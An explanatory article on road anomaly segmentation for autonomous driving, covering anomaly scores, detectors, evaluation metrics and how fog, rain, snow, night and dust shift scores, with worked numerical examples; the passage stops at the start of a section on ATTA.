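# How weather and road setting affect anomaly detection in autonomous driving, and how benchmarks should sample them

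## What a road anomaly detector does and how it is scored

A road anomaly detector searches a vehicle's camera images for kinds of object that the vehicle's software was not trained to recognise, such as animals or fallen cargo. It supplements ordinary perception, which covers only known categories such as cars, pedestrians and road surfaces. Most of the research has used photographs taken in clear weather. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* that the common benchmarks largely neglect rain, fog and darkness, and that a detector that scores well on them may do badly in bad weather. Whether it does, and whether a benchmark would show it, depends on what the detector computes and how researchers score its output.

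A road anomaly detector has to mark the pixels in a camera image that fit none of the classes used by the car's semantic segmentation network, the neural network that assigns each pixel to a class. A network trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street photographs, uses that dataset's 19 classes, which include road, sidewalk, vegetation, car and person. It has no class for cows or for "something else", so when a cow stands on the road, the network must still assign each of the cow's pixels to one of the 19. It may label some as person and others as terrain or, worst of all, as road. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, warn that classifying a rock or an animal as road could cause fatal collisions.

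*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car is therefore not an anomaly just because its colour is absent from that data, and by the same logic neither is a road under snow. Work on single images usually uses the word in this sense. Video researchers often apply it to odd trajectories and traffic violations, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), whose own taxonomy also includes abnormal weather.

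Cityscapes became the usual training set because it had high-quality public labels for street scenes and later benchmarks defined normal as its 19 classes. Its photographs show daytime streets in fair weather, mostly in German cities. The standard anomaly benchmarks are LostAndFound, Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one test set of mostly large objects (RoadAnomaly21) and one of mostly small objects (RoadObstacle21).

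### From class scores to an anomaly score

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that takes an image of H × W pixels and assigns each pixel an anomaly score. Comparing each score with a threshold then determines which pixels are flagged as anomalies.

The cheapest scores reuse what the segmentation network computes anyway. For each pixel the network produces one real number per class, called a logit. Write zₖ for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

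pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Four common anomaly scores use these quantities. The table gives their formulas, with signs chosen so that a higher value means "more anomalous", and calculates each score for two invented pixels in a three-class network. The asphalt pixel has logits 12, 4 and 3, and the cow pixel has logits 6, −2 and −3.

| Score | Formula | Asphalt pixel | Cow pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
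| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − maxₖ pₖ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ zₖ | −12 | −6 |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | −12.0 | −6.0 |

Maximum softmax and entropy give the two pixels identical scores because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Every logit of the cow pixel is six lower than the corresponding logit of the asphalt pixel, so those differences are the same. Maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, so they distinguish the cow from the asphalt.

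The oldest of the four is maximum softmax, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for inputs classified as a whole. They found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get a lower top probability than familiar ones, which is enough for a usable detector. But the probability itself is a poor measure of confidence. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned 91% probability to its top digit. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, from 0 when one class has all the probability to log 19, about 2.9, when all 19 are equal. Entropy probably adds little to maximum softmax, since Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related measure and found that its results were highly correlated with those of maximum softmax.

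In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argue for scoring anomalies by the maximum logit because softmax splits probability between similar classes. An ordinary vehicle that could be a truck or a bus therefore gets a low top probability, and hence a high anomaly score, only because its exact class is hard to determine.

Energy is calculated from all the logits, not just the largest. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compare two real images, one of a familiar kind and one from a different dataset. Their top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The paper also shows that softmax loses this information because the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For a familiar image, the energy tends to be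 low and the maximum logit high, so adding them cancels part of the signal.

A better formula improves detection on road scenes, but not enough. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports an average precision of 6.0 out of 100 for maximum softmax and 18.8 for maximum logit on the LostAndFound part of Fishyscapes.

### Pasted objects and whole regions

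Larger gains came from outlier exposure, which means showing the network some foreign objects during training. For their detector, PEBAL, Tian and colleagues cut objects out of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, paste them into Cityscapes scenes, and label their pixels as an added twentieth class. Training lowers the energy of normal pixels and raises that of pasted pixels. It also lowers the penalty for choosing the twentieth class wherever the energy is high. Training changes only the last block of the network. The anomaly score on a new image is the energy, smoothed over neighbouring pixels.

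*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduces RPL, which freezes the segmentation network and trains a small add-on module that feeds into the network's final stage. Freezing the network preserves its accuracy on known classes, which retraining can damage. The module learns to reproduce the network's original output on normal pixels and to raise the energy on pasted objects. Because earlier detectors failed when the scene changed from city to country, the training also uses COCO objects in their original surroundings.

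A pasted object keeps its original lighting and orientation, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a detector can use such cues to find it, whatever the object is. Plain pasting also puts every foreign object in a Cityscapes street, so the extra training adds new objects but no new weather.

PEBAL and RPL score pixels individually, which tends to produce speckled maps and false alarms along the edges of things. Mask-based detectors work with regions. The underlying network, usually Mask2Former, predicts a fixed number of regions. For each region, it outputs a mask (how strongly each pixel belongs to the region) and a set of class probabilities. Multiplying each region's mask by its class probabilities and adding up the results over all regions gives every pixel a score for every class.

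Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) introduced the detector Mask2Anomaly in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*. Its anomaly score is one minus the highest of these class scores. That score alone worked badly, so they added attention that also covers the background, training with pasted objects, and a filter that sets the score to zero wherever the network labels the image as amorphous background other than road, such as sky or vegetation. The false positive rate was on average 60% lower than the previous best method's. The filter depends on correct segmentation, so if the network mistook a cow for vegetation, the filter would remove the cow along with the false alarms.

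*RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022), short for "rejected by all", sums over all classes where Mask2Anomaly takes the maximum. Its anomaly score is −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ), where Lₖ is the pixel's score for class k. A pixel on the border between road and sidewalk gets a middling score for each. Its highest class score is therefore low, and a rule based on the maximum may flag it, but the sum stays high, so RbA does not flag it. A cow that no predicted region covers has a low sum, so RbA flags it. Fine-tuning with pasted objects changes only 0.21% of the network's parameters.

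These detectors all date from before 2025 and no longer score highest, but researchers still compare new methods with them. Yan and Elger compare their method with maximum softmax, maximum logit, PEBAL, RPL, RbA and Mask2Anomaly, and He and colleagues' table still includes entropy. PixOOD, a newer method, uses no pasted objects. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that training condenses the image features of each known class into 1,000 prototypes, and the detector flags a patch that is improbable under every class. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) argues that most earlier detectors respond to unusual texture. It adds training images that place ordinary roadside objects from Cityscapes in the roadway, so that the objects are out of place but have normal texture.

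The table shows results on the RoadAnomaly benchmark, in percent. The first two rows come from Yan and Elger, and the rest from Mu and colleagues. AP is average precision (higher is better), and FPR95 is a false alarm rate (lower is better).

| Detector | Year | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2016 | 20.6 | 68.4 |
| Maximum logit | 2019 | 24.4 | 64.9 |
| PEBAL | 2021 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
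| RPL | 2022 | 71.6 | 17.7 |
| RbA | 2022 | 85.4 | 6.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | 79.7 | 13.5 |
| PixOOD | 2026 (journal version) | 96.4 | 4.3 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 94.1 | 4.0 |

Some of this progress came from stronger underlying networks rather than from the scoring ideas. Mask2Anomaly used a ResNet-50, a fairly small image network, while LARAD starts from a large vision transformer with extensive prior training.

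### AP, FPR95 and AUROC

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its score map with a hand-drawn map of the true anomalies. They leave out pixels marked "void", such as those in distant mountains or ambiguous regions. At a given threshold, recall is the share of anomaly pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags.

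AP (some papers write AuPRC) is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the anomaly pixels. The evaluator uses the labels of each test set to find that threshold, which a vehicle cannot do. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random anomaly pixel scores higher than a random normal one, so a random detector gets 50%. Papers on image classification sometimes swap the two classes in FPR95. In the energy paper, for example, Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the normal images and measure the share of foreign images that are also accepted.

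A worked example shows how differently these measures behave. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the anomaly pixels and 5% of the normal ones in every scene. It processes two images of 2048 × 1024 pixels (about 2.1 million in total per image), the size of a Cityscapes photograph. In the first, the anomaly is small and covers 0.12% of the frame, roughly a square of 50 by 50 pixels. In the second, it is close to the camera and covers 13%.

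| | Small object (0.12%) | Large object (13%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly pixels | 2,500 | 273,000 |
| Anomaly pixels flagged | 2,400 | 259,000 |
| Normal pixels | 2,095,000 | 1,825,000 |
| Normal pixels flagged | 105,000 | 91,000 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 74% |

The detector and its error rates are the same in both columns, with an FPR95 of 5% in each. Its precision at that threshold differs by a factor of more than thirty, so its AP, which is computed from precision, differs too. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that even a random detector has an AP about equal to the share of anomaly pixels, which is 0.12% in one image and 13% in the other.

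These shares are close to those of real benchmarks. Chan and colleagues report that anomalies make up 0.12% of all pixels in RoadObstacle21 and 13.83% in RoadAnomaly21. Excluding void pixels raises the share in RoadObstacle21 to about 0.3%, which narrows the contrast a little and would raise the precision in the example from 2% to between 5% and 6%. Actual results still show the effect. Maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 72.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 16.6 on RoadObstacle21, so it wrongly flags far fewer normal pixels on RoadObstacle21. Yet its AP is also lower there, at 15.7 compared with 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21.

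AP therefore cannot be compared across benchmarks whose objects differ in size, or across weather conditions within one benchmark if object sizes differ between them. If the foggy images show closer animals than the clear ones, AP can be higher in fog even though the detector performs worse there.

AUROC does not depend on the share of anomaly pixels, but it can make a weak detector look good. In Yan and Elger's comparison, maximum softmax has an AUROC of 87.0 on Fishyscapes' LostAndFound images, which is good on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, though they admit the scale is debatable. On the same images, its AP is 6.0 and its FPR95 is 45.6, so catching 95% of the anomaly pixels would also flag almost half of the normal pixels.

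Scores also depend on which normal pixels are counted. De Martino and colleagues evaluated a compact version of PixOOD on LostAndFound twice, first on the road region alone, as in the standard protocol, and then on the full frame. AP fell from 87.46 to 0.20, barely above chance. A larger proportion of normal pixels would lower AP by itself, but FPR95, which doesn't depend on that proportion, also rose from 1.81 to 70.49. The detector had given high anomaly scores to much of the scenery beside and above the road, and the standard protocol doesn't count those false alarms.

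## Why a detector trained in clear weather confuses conditions with objects

A detector trained on clear-weather streets gives a high anomaly score to anything that looks different from those streets, including a cow or an ordinary road in thick fog. The score does not show whether a new object or new weather raised it.

### Two shifts and one score

Researchers treat training data as draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is an image and Y is the class label of each pixel. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines two ways in which test data, with distribution Q, can differ from it. Under covariate shift, Q(X) differs from P(X) but the set of classes stays the same, as when fog settles on a Cityscapes street. Under semantic shift, the set of classes changes, as when a cow stands in the street in clear weather. Both shifts occur when a cow stands in a foggy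 street.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, explain that semantic shift changes the distribution of labels P(Y) and, because new objects look different, also changes the distribution of inputs P(X). Covariate shift changes only P(X). A detector on the road receives X but never Y, so any score that rises as X becomes less typical will respond to both shifts.

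Scores based on logits have the same weakness. Suppose fog hides the texture the network uses to recognise the asphalt in the earlier three-class example, and the asphalt's logits drop to 6, −2 and −3, the same as the cow's. The foggy asphalt and the cow then get the same energy, −6.0, and no other score computed from these logits alone could separate them.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Many different images share any given score, so one can make some of those images more common and others rarer without changing how often the score occurs. Doing this in two ways gives two different distributions of images with identical distributions of scores, and no test based on the score alone can tell them apart. The proof shows that such pairs exist for practically every single-number score, but it does not show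 that fog and cows are such a pair, so a score that separates them may still exist.

Jaziri and colleagues' experiments are closer to the practical problem, though they used small photographs of single objects, not road scenes. Several standard detectors easily distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But the scores of altered familiar images overlapped heavily with those of new kinds of image, and classifiers were much worse at identifying the type of shift from the score. Their own method instead records several measurements while a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, reconstructs each image. These measurements were often enough to identify the type of shift.

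A detector also cannot learn from clear-weather data which changes matter. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a toy example with two features, both usually close to zero, in which the label depends only on the sign of the first. A new point with the values 1 and 1,000 lies far outside the training data, but the rule that worked in training still classifies it easily. Whether a detector should flag the point depends on whether the second feature is really irrelevant, which the training data do not show. Similarly, a training set of dry German streets contains no evidence that a road covered in snow is still a road.

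The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most work looks for semantic shift, but that some researchers would also reject covariate-shifted inputs because models often fail on them. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) deliberately detects both shifts together. This suits a monitor that checks whether the driving software can rely on a whole image, but not a detector that has to locate an obstacle, because an alarm covering the entire road doesn't show where the obstacle is.

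### What each condition does to the image

Fog has the simplest physics. It removes some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and scatters other light into the camera's view. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate it with the standard equation:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself (the airlight), d is the distance to the object, and β measures the fog's density. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. An obstacle and the road beside it, if they are at the same distance, have the same airlight term, so it cancels when we subtract one brightness from the other. The difference in brightness between them is therefore the clear-air difference multiplied by t.

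By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β = ln 20 / visibility, or about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. At 100 m visibility, β is about 0.03, and an obstacle 50 m away keeps exp(−0.03 × 50), or about 22%, of its contrast. The table gives the share for other distances and densities.

| Visibility | β (per metre) | 10 m away | 25 m away | 50 m away | 100 m away |
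|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 95% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 84% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 74% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 55% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

The three lowest visibilities in the table come from FogDrive, and the 600 m row is the lightest fog in *SynFog* (2024), another synthetic dataset. An obstacle 50 m away keeps 78% of its contrast in SynFog's lightest fog but as little as 5% in FogDrive, so the label "fog" on a test image means little without a visibility figure.

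The equation also shows how fog can cause false alarms and misses in the same picture. In an example where brightness runs from 0 to 1, asphalt is 0.4, a dark obstacle is 0.2, airlight is 0.8 and visibility is 100 m. At 10 m, the asphalt appears at 0.50 and the obstacle at 0.36. At 50 m, they appear at 0.71 and 0.67. At that distance the asphalt is much brighter than any in the training data, which may raise its anomaly score and cause a false alarm. The obstacle is almost as bright as the asphalt, which may lower the obstacle's score and cause a miss.

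This model assumes uniform fog and a constant airlight. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which used it to add fog to Cityscapes, notes that the constant-airlight assumption generally holds only by day. At night each headlamp and street lamp lights up the fog around it, so adding daytime fog to a dark photograph does not reproduce a foggy night.

Rain changes the road surface as well as the air. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) presents a rain simulator that adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks in turn. The simulator creates reflections by mirroring the upper part of the image about the horizon, blurring it, and blending it into the road and sidewalk. In tests of two segmentation networks, adding reflections to images that already had streaks caused the largest drop in accuracy, and puddles lowered it slightly further.

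A second experiment also suggests that rain causes errors mainly on paved surfaces. When Tijink and colleagues retrained networks with some synthetic rain and tested them on real rain, road and sidewalk improved most. Overlap with the correct labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.10 for road and 0.13 for sidewalk in one network, and by 0.19 and 0.23 in another. Sky and vegetation hardly changed. These results are for known classes, not anomaly scores, but they matter for anomaly detection because a reflection makes parts of buildings, lamps and cars appear on the road, where a detector looks for obstacles.

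Drops on the lens are a separate problem because they blur or bend whatever lies behind them and stay in place while the scene moves. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) studied them with a pair of cameras, one wet and one dry, and lists semantic segmentation and road-marking recognition among the tasks they affect. Tijink and colleagues note that such drops are frequent in ACDC, a dataset of real driving photographs in bad weather. Their simulator leaves the drops out, so a test with simulated rain can omit a common effect of real rain.

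Snow on the ground can completely change how a road looks. *SnowyLane* (2025), a simulated dataset of rural roads, has three levels of snow cover. At the lowest, the surroundings are white, but the road is only wet and its markings are visible. At the middle level, vehicles have left tracks and snow hides some of the markings. At the highest, snow hides both the markings and the asphalt. A network that recognises roads by grey texture and painted lines has neither cue at this level, although the surface still belongs to a known class. Snow can also cover fallen cargo, making it the same colour as the road.

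Falling snow hides parts of the scene behind moving flakes. This effect is hard to study because nobody can photograph the same moving scene with and without the flakes. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) obtained a clean reference by pointing a snow machine at a printed poster and moving the camera along a rail. Its recordings from a car in real snowfall had no such reference, so those results could be judged only by eye. A blizzard combines flakes close to the lens with a white haze that hides distant objects much as dense fog does.

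At night the main problem is lack of light. *ISETHDR* (2024) calculates that in large parts of a night scene, a typical small camera pixel collects only a few dozen photons in a 16-millisecond exposure. Photon counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the mean. If a patch of road yields 36 photons per pixel on average, the standard deviation is 6. An obstacle 20% darker yields about 29, a difference of only 7. With a hundred times more light, the difference would be 720 photons, 12 times the standard deviation of 60. Averaging over neighbouring pixels recovers some of the lost contrast, but it also blurs small objects.

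Headlamps cause the opposite problem. *Unified Low-Light Traffic Image Enhancement via Multi-Stage Illumination Recovery* (2025) describes saturated regions where direct light destroys all detail, next to dark regions with little texture. Light scattered inside the lens also spreads around each lamp and can outshine darker parts of the scene nearby. Some of these problems can also occur by day, for example in tunnels. *PERSTAT* (Hasegawa and Katano, 2026) points out that the light changes abruptly at a tunnel and that noise rises when the camera increases its gain, the electronic amplification of the signal.

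Like fog, dust lowers contrast, but it also changes the colours in an image. Fog scatters all visible wavelengths about equally, which is why SynFog uses one coefficient for all of them. According to *Fast Dust Sand Image Enhancement Based on Color Correction* (2023), sand particles scatter and absorb particular parts of the spectrum and leave a yellowish or reddish cast, so methods for removing haze don't work well on dust. Giving each colour its own β and airlight adapts the fog equation to dust. If β were 0.02 for red and 0.04 for blue (invented values), an object 50 m away would keep 37% of its contrast in red and 14% in blue. Grey fog is therefore a poor substitute for a sandstorm in a benchmark.

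### False alarms and missed objects

Weather can raise the scores of normal pixels, lower the scores of anomalies, or do both. To see why the difference matters, suppose that in clear weather the scores of normal pixels follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of anomaly pixels follow N(4,1). A threshold of 2.355 catches 95% of the anomaly pixels and wrongly flags about 1% of the normal ones. The threshold stays fixed when the weather changes.

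| Situation | Mean score of normal pixels | Mean score of anomaly pixels | Normal pixels flagged | Anomaly pixels missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0 | 4 | 1% | 5% |
| Known things look strange | 2 | 4 | 36% | 5% |
| Anomalies are harder to see | 0 | 3 | 1% | 26% |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 36% | 26% |

In the second row, the detector still finds the cow but also flags more than a third of the rest of the image, which might happen on a wet road full of reflections. In the third row, it raises few false alarms but misses a quarter of the anomaly pixels. This might happen with distant obstacles in fog, because their pixels resemble the surrounding road and the network may classify them as road.

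Changing the threshold cannot fully fix either failure, because the weather has moved the two groups of scores closer together. Raising the threshold to 4.355 would bring the false alarms in the second row back to 1%, but the detector would then miss 64% of the anomaly pixels. Lowering it to 1.355 would bring the misses in the third row back to 5%, but false alarms would rise to about 9%.

### Training on weather, on objects, or on both

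Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) argued early, in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, that test sets should contain bad weather and exotic locations as well as unknown objects. Their network had one output for the known classes and another for outliers, and they trained it on images with foreign objects pasted in. They tested it on WildDash, a collection of difficult and varied driving photographs, with animals pasted in.

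The detector's AP was 13.85 when its normal scenes came from Cityscapes, 46.83 when they came from Vistas, which has more varied cameras, weather and times of day, and 53.68 with both datasets. Bevandić and colleagues attribute low scores on this test largely to false alarms on ordinary parts of the WildDash images, which corresponds to the second row of the table above. Cityscapes and Vistas also differ in cameras, places and image resolution, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from weather. More recently, Xia and colleagues found that even Mask2Anomaly has marked weaknesses in rain and low light.

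Training with foreign objects can itself make a network less reliable in altered conditions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain why for classifiers of whole images. A common form of outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all K classes whenever it sees an unknown object. They prove a lower bound on the error for known classes under covariate shift:

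error ≥ C − √2·√(L − log K) − 2D

L measures how far the network's predictions on unknown objects are from an even spread, and its minimum is log K. D measures how different altered known images are from unknown ones, and C is a constant. As training pushes L towards log K, the middle term vanishes and the bound rises. If D is also small, because familiar objects in bad weather resemble unknown ones, the error on those familiar objects cannot be small.

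Experiments partly support this, though they altered images with random noise rather than weather. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues gradually strengthened this kind of training. The share of unknown images that the network classified as familiar fell from 35% to 6%, while the error on noisy familiar images rose from 10% to 19%. On 200 classes from ImageNet, a larger photographic dataset, the loss of accuracy was much smaller, at most about 1.5 percentage points.

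Zhang and colleagues also argue that the trade-off can be avoided. Their method raises a separate measure of unfamiliarity on unknown images and leaves the spread of the class probabilities unchanged. The bound applies to detectors that measure unfamiliarity by uncertainty about the class, so a separate measure can avoid it. On CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy on noisy images from 87.4% to 88.0% and reduced the share of unknown images the network accepted from 42.0% to 5.9%.

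For road scenes, the most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues. They compared networks trained to cope with changed appearance, networks trained to find anomalies, and their own method, which trains for both. They used two datasets that combine unknown objects with altered conditions. ACDC-POC has objects painted into real bad-weather photographs, and MUAD is simulated. The table gives their results in percent for one type of network, DeepLabv3+. The last measure, mIoU, covers only known classes. It is the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes, so higher is better.

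| Training | ACDC-POC: AP | FPR95 | mIoU | MUAD: AP | FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Appearance: altered colour, blur and contrast | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| Appearance: RobustNet | 4.4 | 62.7 | 47.4 | 2.3 | 58.6 | 32.2 |
| Anomalies: PEBAL | 20.7 | 14.4 | 45.6 | 7.8 | 47.6 | 29.1 |
| Anomalies, some varied scenery: RPL | 77.8 | 1.2 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
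| Anomalies plus altered colour, blur and contrast | 80.7 | 1.3 | 46.8 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Gao and colleagues' joint training | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

Training on images with altered colour, blur and contrast made anomaly detection worse on both datasets. A plausible reason is that it trains the network to stay confident when colours and textures change, and unknown objects also appear partly as changes in colour and texture. RobustNet, which filters visual style information out of the network's features, raised FPR95 on ACDC-POC but improved all three measures on MUAD. Training for robustness alone can therefore make a network miss unknown objects, though it doesn't always.

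The opposite failure, in which anomaly training makes a network flag known things that look different, shows less clearly in these numbers. PEBAL's mIoU is only slightly lower than with ordinary training, and mIoU measures misclassified pixels rather than false anomaly alarms. The score maps published by Gao and colleagues show the failure more directly, with RPL giving high anomaly scores to known objects whose appearance has changed, such as cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in different clothes.

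Their own method starts from the label maps of Cityscapes. They paste the outline of a foreign object into a label map, and the image generator ControlNet draws a complete new street from it. A text prompt specifies one of 100 cities, day or night, and cloudy, rainy, snowy, foggy or clear weather. Generating the object and the weather together avoids the mismatched lighting of an object pasted into an existing picture. An automatic check discards pictures in which the generator left the object out or drew something of a known class instead.

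The anomaly score uses the energy formula, but with its own set of weights. These begin as a copy of the classifier's weights, and training then adjusts them. Let u_i be the score of a normal pixel in the original image, u_c that of a normal pixel in a generated image, and u_o that of a foreign object. The loss adds three terms over many such pixels:

max(0, λ₁ − (u_o − u_i)) + max(0, λ₂ − (u_o − u_c)) + max(0, λ₃ + (u_c − u_i))

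The λs are margins, set to 10, 5 and 5 for DeepLabv3+. The first term requires a foreign object to score well above clear-weather road, and the second requires it to score well above road in changed weather. The third penalises changed-weather road for scoring higher than the same road in the original picture. Gao and colleagues say they want these two scores to be equal, but the third term reaches zero only when the changed road scores λ₃ lower.

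For example, if clear road scores −12, snowy road −7 and a sofa −3, the three terms are 1, 1 and 10. Most of the penalty comes from the snowy road, whose score is too close to the sofa's. If training lowers the snowy road's score to −8, the terms become 1, 0 and 9. PEBAL and RPL have no term that compares a road in two kinds of weather.

Training has two stages. The first trains only the new score weights and keeps the network frozen. The second also trains the network's features, using both this loss and the usual loss for known classes. Because the generator sometimes produces things that don't match the label map, training excludes the 20% of pixels with the largest classification loss.

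A further comparison separates the effect of the generated images from that of the loss. Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on their generated images instead of its usual pasted objects. On RoadAnomaly, which consists of real photographs, AP rose from 79.7 to 85.5, but FPR95 also rose, from 13.5 to 22.4. When they added the new loss and training stages, AP reached 90.2 and FPR95 fell to 7.5. PixOOD and LARAD have since done better on that benchmark, but the comparison shows that varied weather in the training images is not enough, and that the loss must also train the detector to keep the score low when the weather changes.

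Showing the detector new objects and new weather in the same image also helps. With the same network and benchmark, AP was 83.7 when the generated images added only new objects, 87.6 when some images had new objects and others had new weather, and 90.2 when the same image contained both.

The gains depend on what the generator can draw. It often fails on distant scenes, small objects and text, and fog also hides small, distant obstacles first. On ACDC-POC, the detector's mIoU was higher than RPL's at night (35.4 versus 24.4) but lower in fog (69.1 versus 71.2). The prompts name only cities and include neither dust nor blizzards, so a desert road in a sandstorm would be as new to this detector as to one trained only on Cityscapes.

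## Experiments that add smog and blur to the same images

Researchers can isolate the effect of weather on a detector by changing only the weather in a set of test images. The objects keep their size and position, so a change in AP comes from the detector's response to the weather, not from differences in object size.

*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) adds smog, colour shifts and blur to the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static. These images are Cityscapes street scenes with objects blended in from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. For a detector trained on Cityscapes, they contain new objects but no new weather. Each image has an independent 50% chance of receiving each alteration, so on average one in eight is left unchanged.

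They ran six detectors on both versions: PEBAL, the four scores computed from logits, and Meta-OOD, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for COCO images.

| Detector | AUROC: original | altered | AP: original | altered | FPR95: original | altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 92.36 | 70.85 | 19.09 | 10.52 | 23.99 | 100.00 |
| Entropy | 93.14 | 71.23 | 26.77 | 14.32 | 23.31 | 100.00 |
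| Maximum logit | 95.66 | 74.13 | 38.64 | 23.60 | 18.26 | 89.94 |
| Energy | 95.90 | 74.02 | 41.68 | 22.36 | 17.78 | 89.94 |
| Meta-OOD | 97.56 | 78.34 | 72.91 | 52.31 | 13.57 | 100.00 |
| PEBAL | 99.61 | 67.63 | 92.08 | 57.02 | 1.52 | 97.17 |
| Average | 95.7 | 72.7 | 48.5 | 30.0 | 16.4 | 96.2 |

On average, AUROC fell by 23.0 points and AP by 18.5, while FPR95 rose by 79.8. The paper's text instead reports a 30% fall in AUROC and a 70% rise in FPR95, but these figures match neither the point differences nor the relative changes. PEBAL had the best AUROC of the six on the original images and the worst on the altered ones.

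Gao, Yan and He attribute the failure mainly to false alarms, in which the detectors gave high scores to ordinary things that looked different. But an FPR95 of 100 also implies misses, because at least one anomaly pixel in twenty must have scored as low as the lowest-scoring ordinary pixels in the set, including those in images without smog. PEBAL's AP of 57 shows that many other anomaly pixels still ranked near the top, probably in the smog-free images.

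A further test applied the alterations to PEBAL one at a time.

| Alteration | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08 | 1.52 |
| Blur | 89.46 | 2.07 |
| Colour shift | 81.93 | 6.26 |
| Smog | 1.58 | 91.82 |

Smog caused nearly all of the drop in performance. With smog alone, PEBAL's AUROC was 48.4, slightly worse than random guessing. AP was much lower than in the mixed test, presumably because every image had smog.

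This smog is only a rough imitation of fog because it adds random haze to the image without regard to distance. It comes from Common Corruptions, a standard set of artificial image alterations. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined whether segmentation networks that cope well with these alterations also cope well with real weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They ran Cityscapes-trained networks on altered Cityscapes images and on ACDC's photographs, then correlated the networks' accuracy on known classes between the two sets.

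Averaged over 15 alterations, the correlation between networks' accuracy on altered images and their accuracy on ACDC was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 when brightness changes stood in for night. Artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did. So a network's result in artificial smog only weakly predicts how it ranks in real fog. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the artificial and real conditions reduce accuracy by the same amount.

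### How ATTA repairs the scores

ATTA (anomaly-aware test-time adaptation) adjusts the network to each image just before scoring it. It needs no labels or advance knowledge of the weather.

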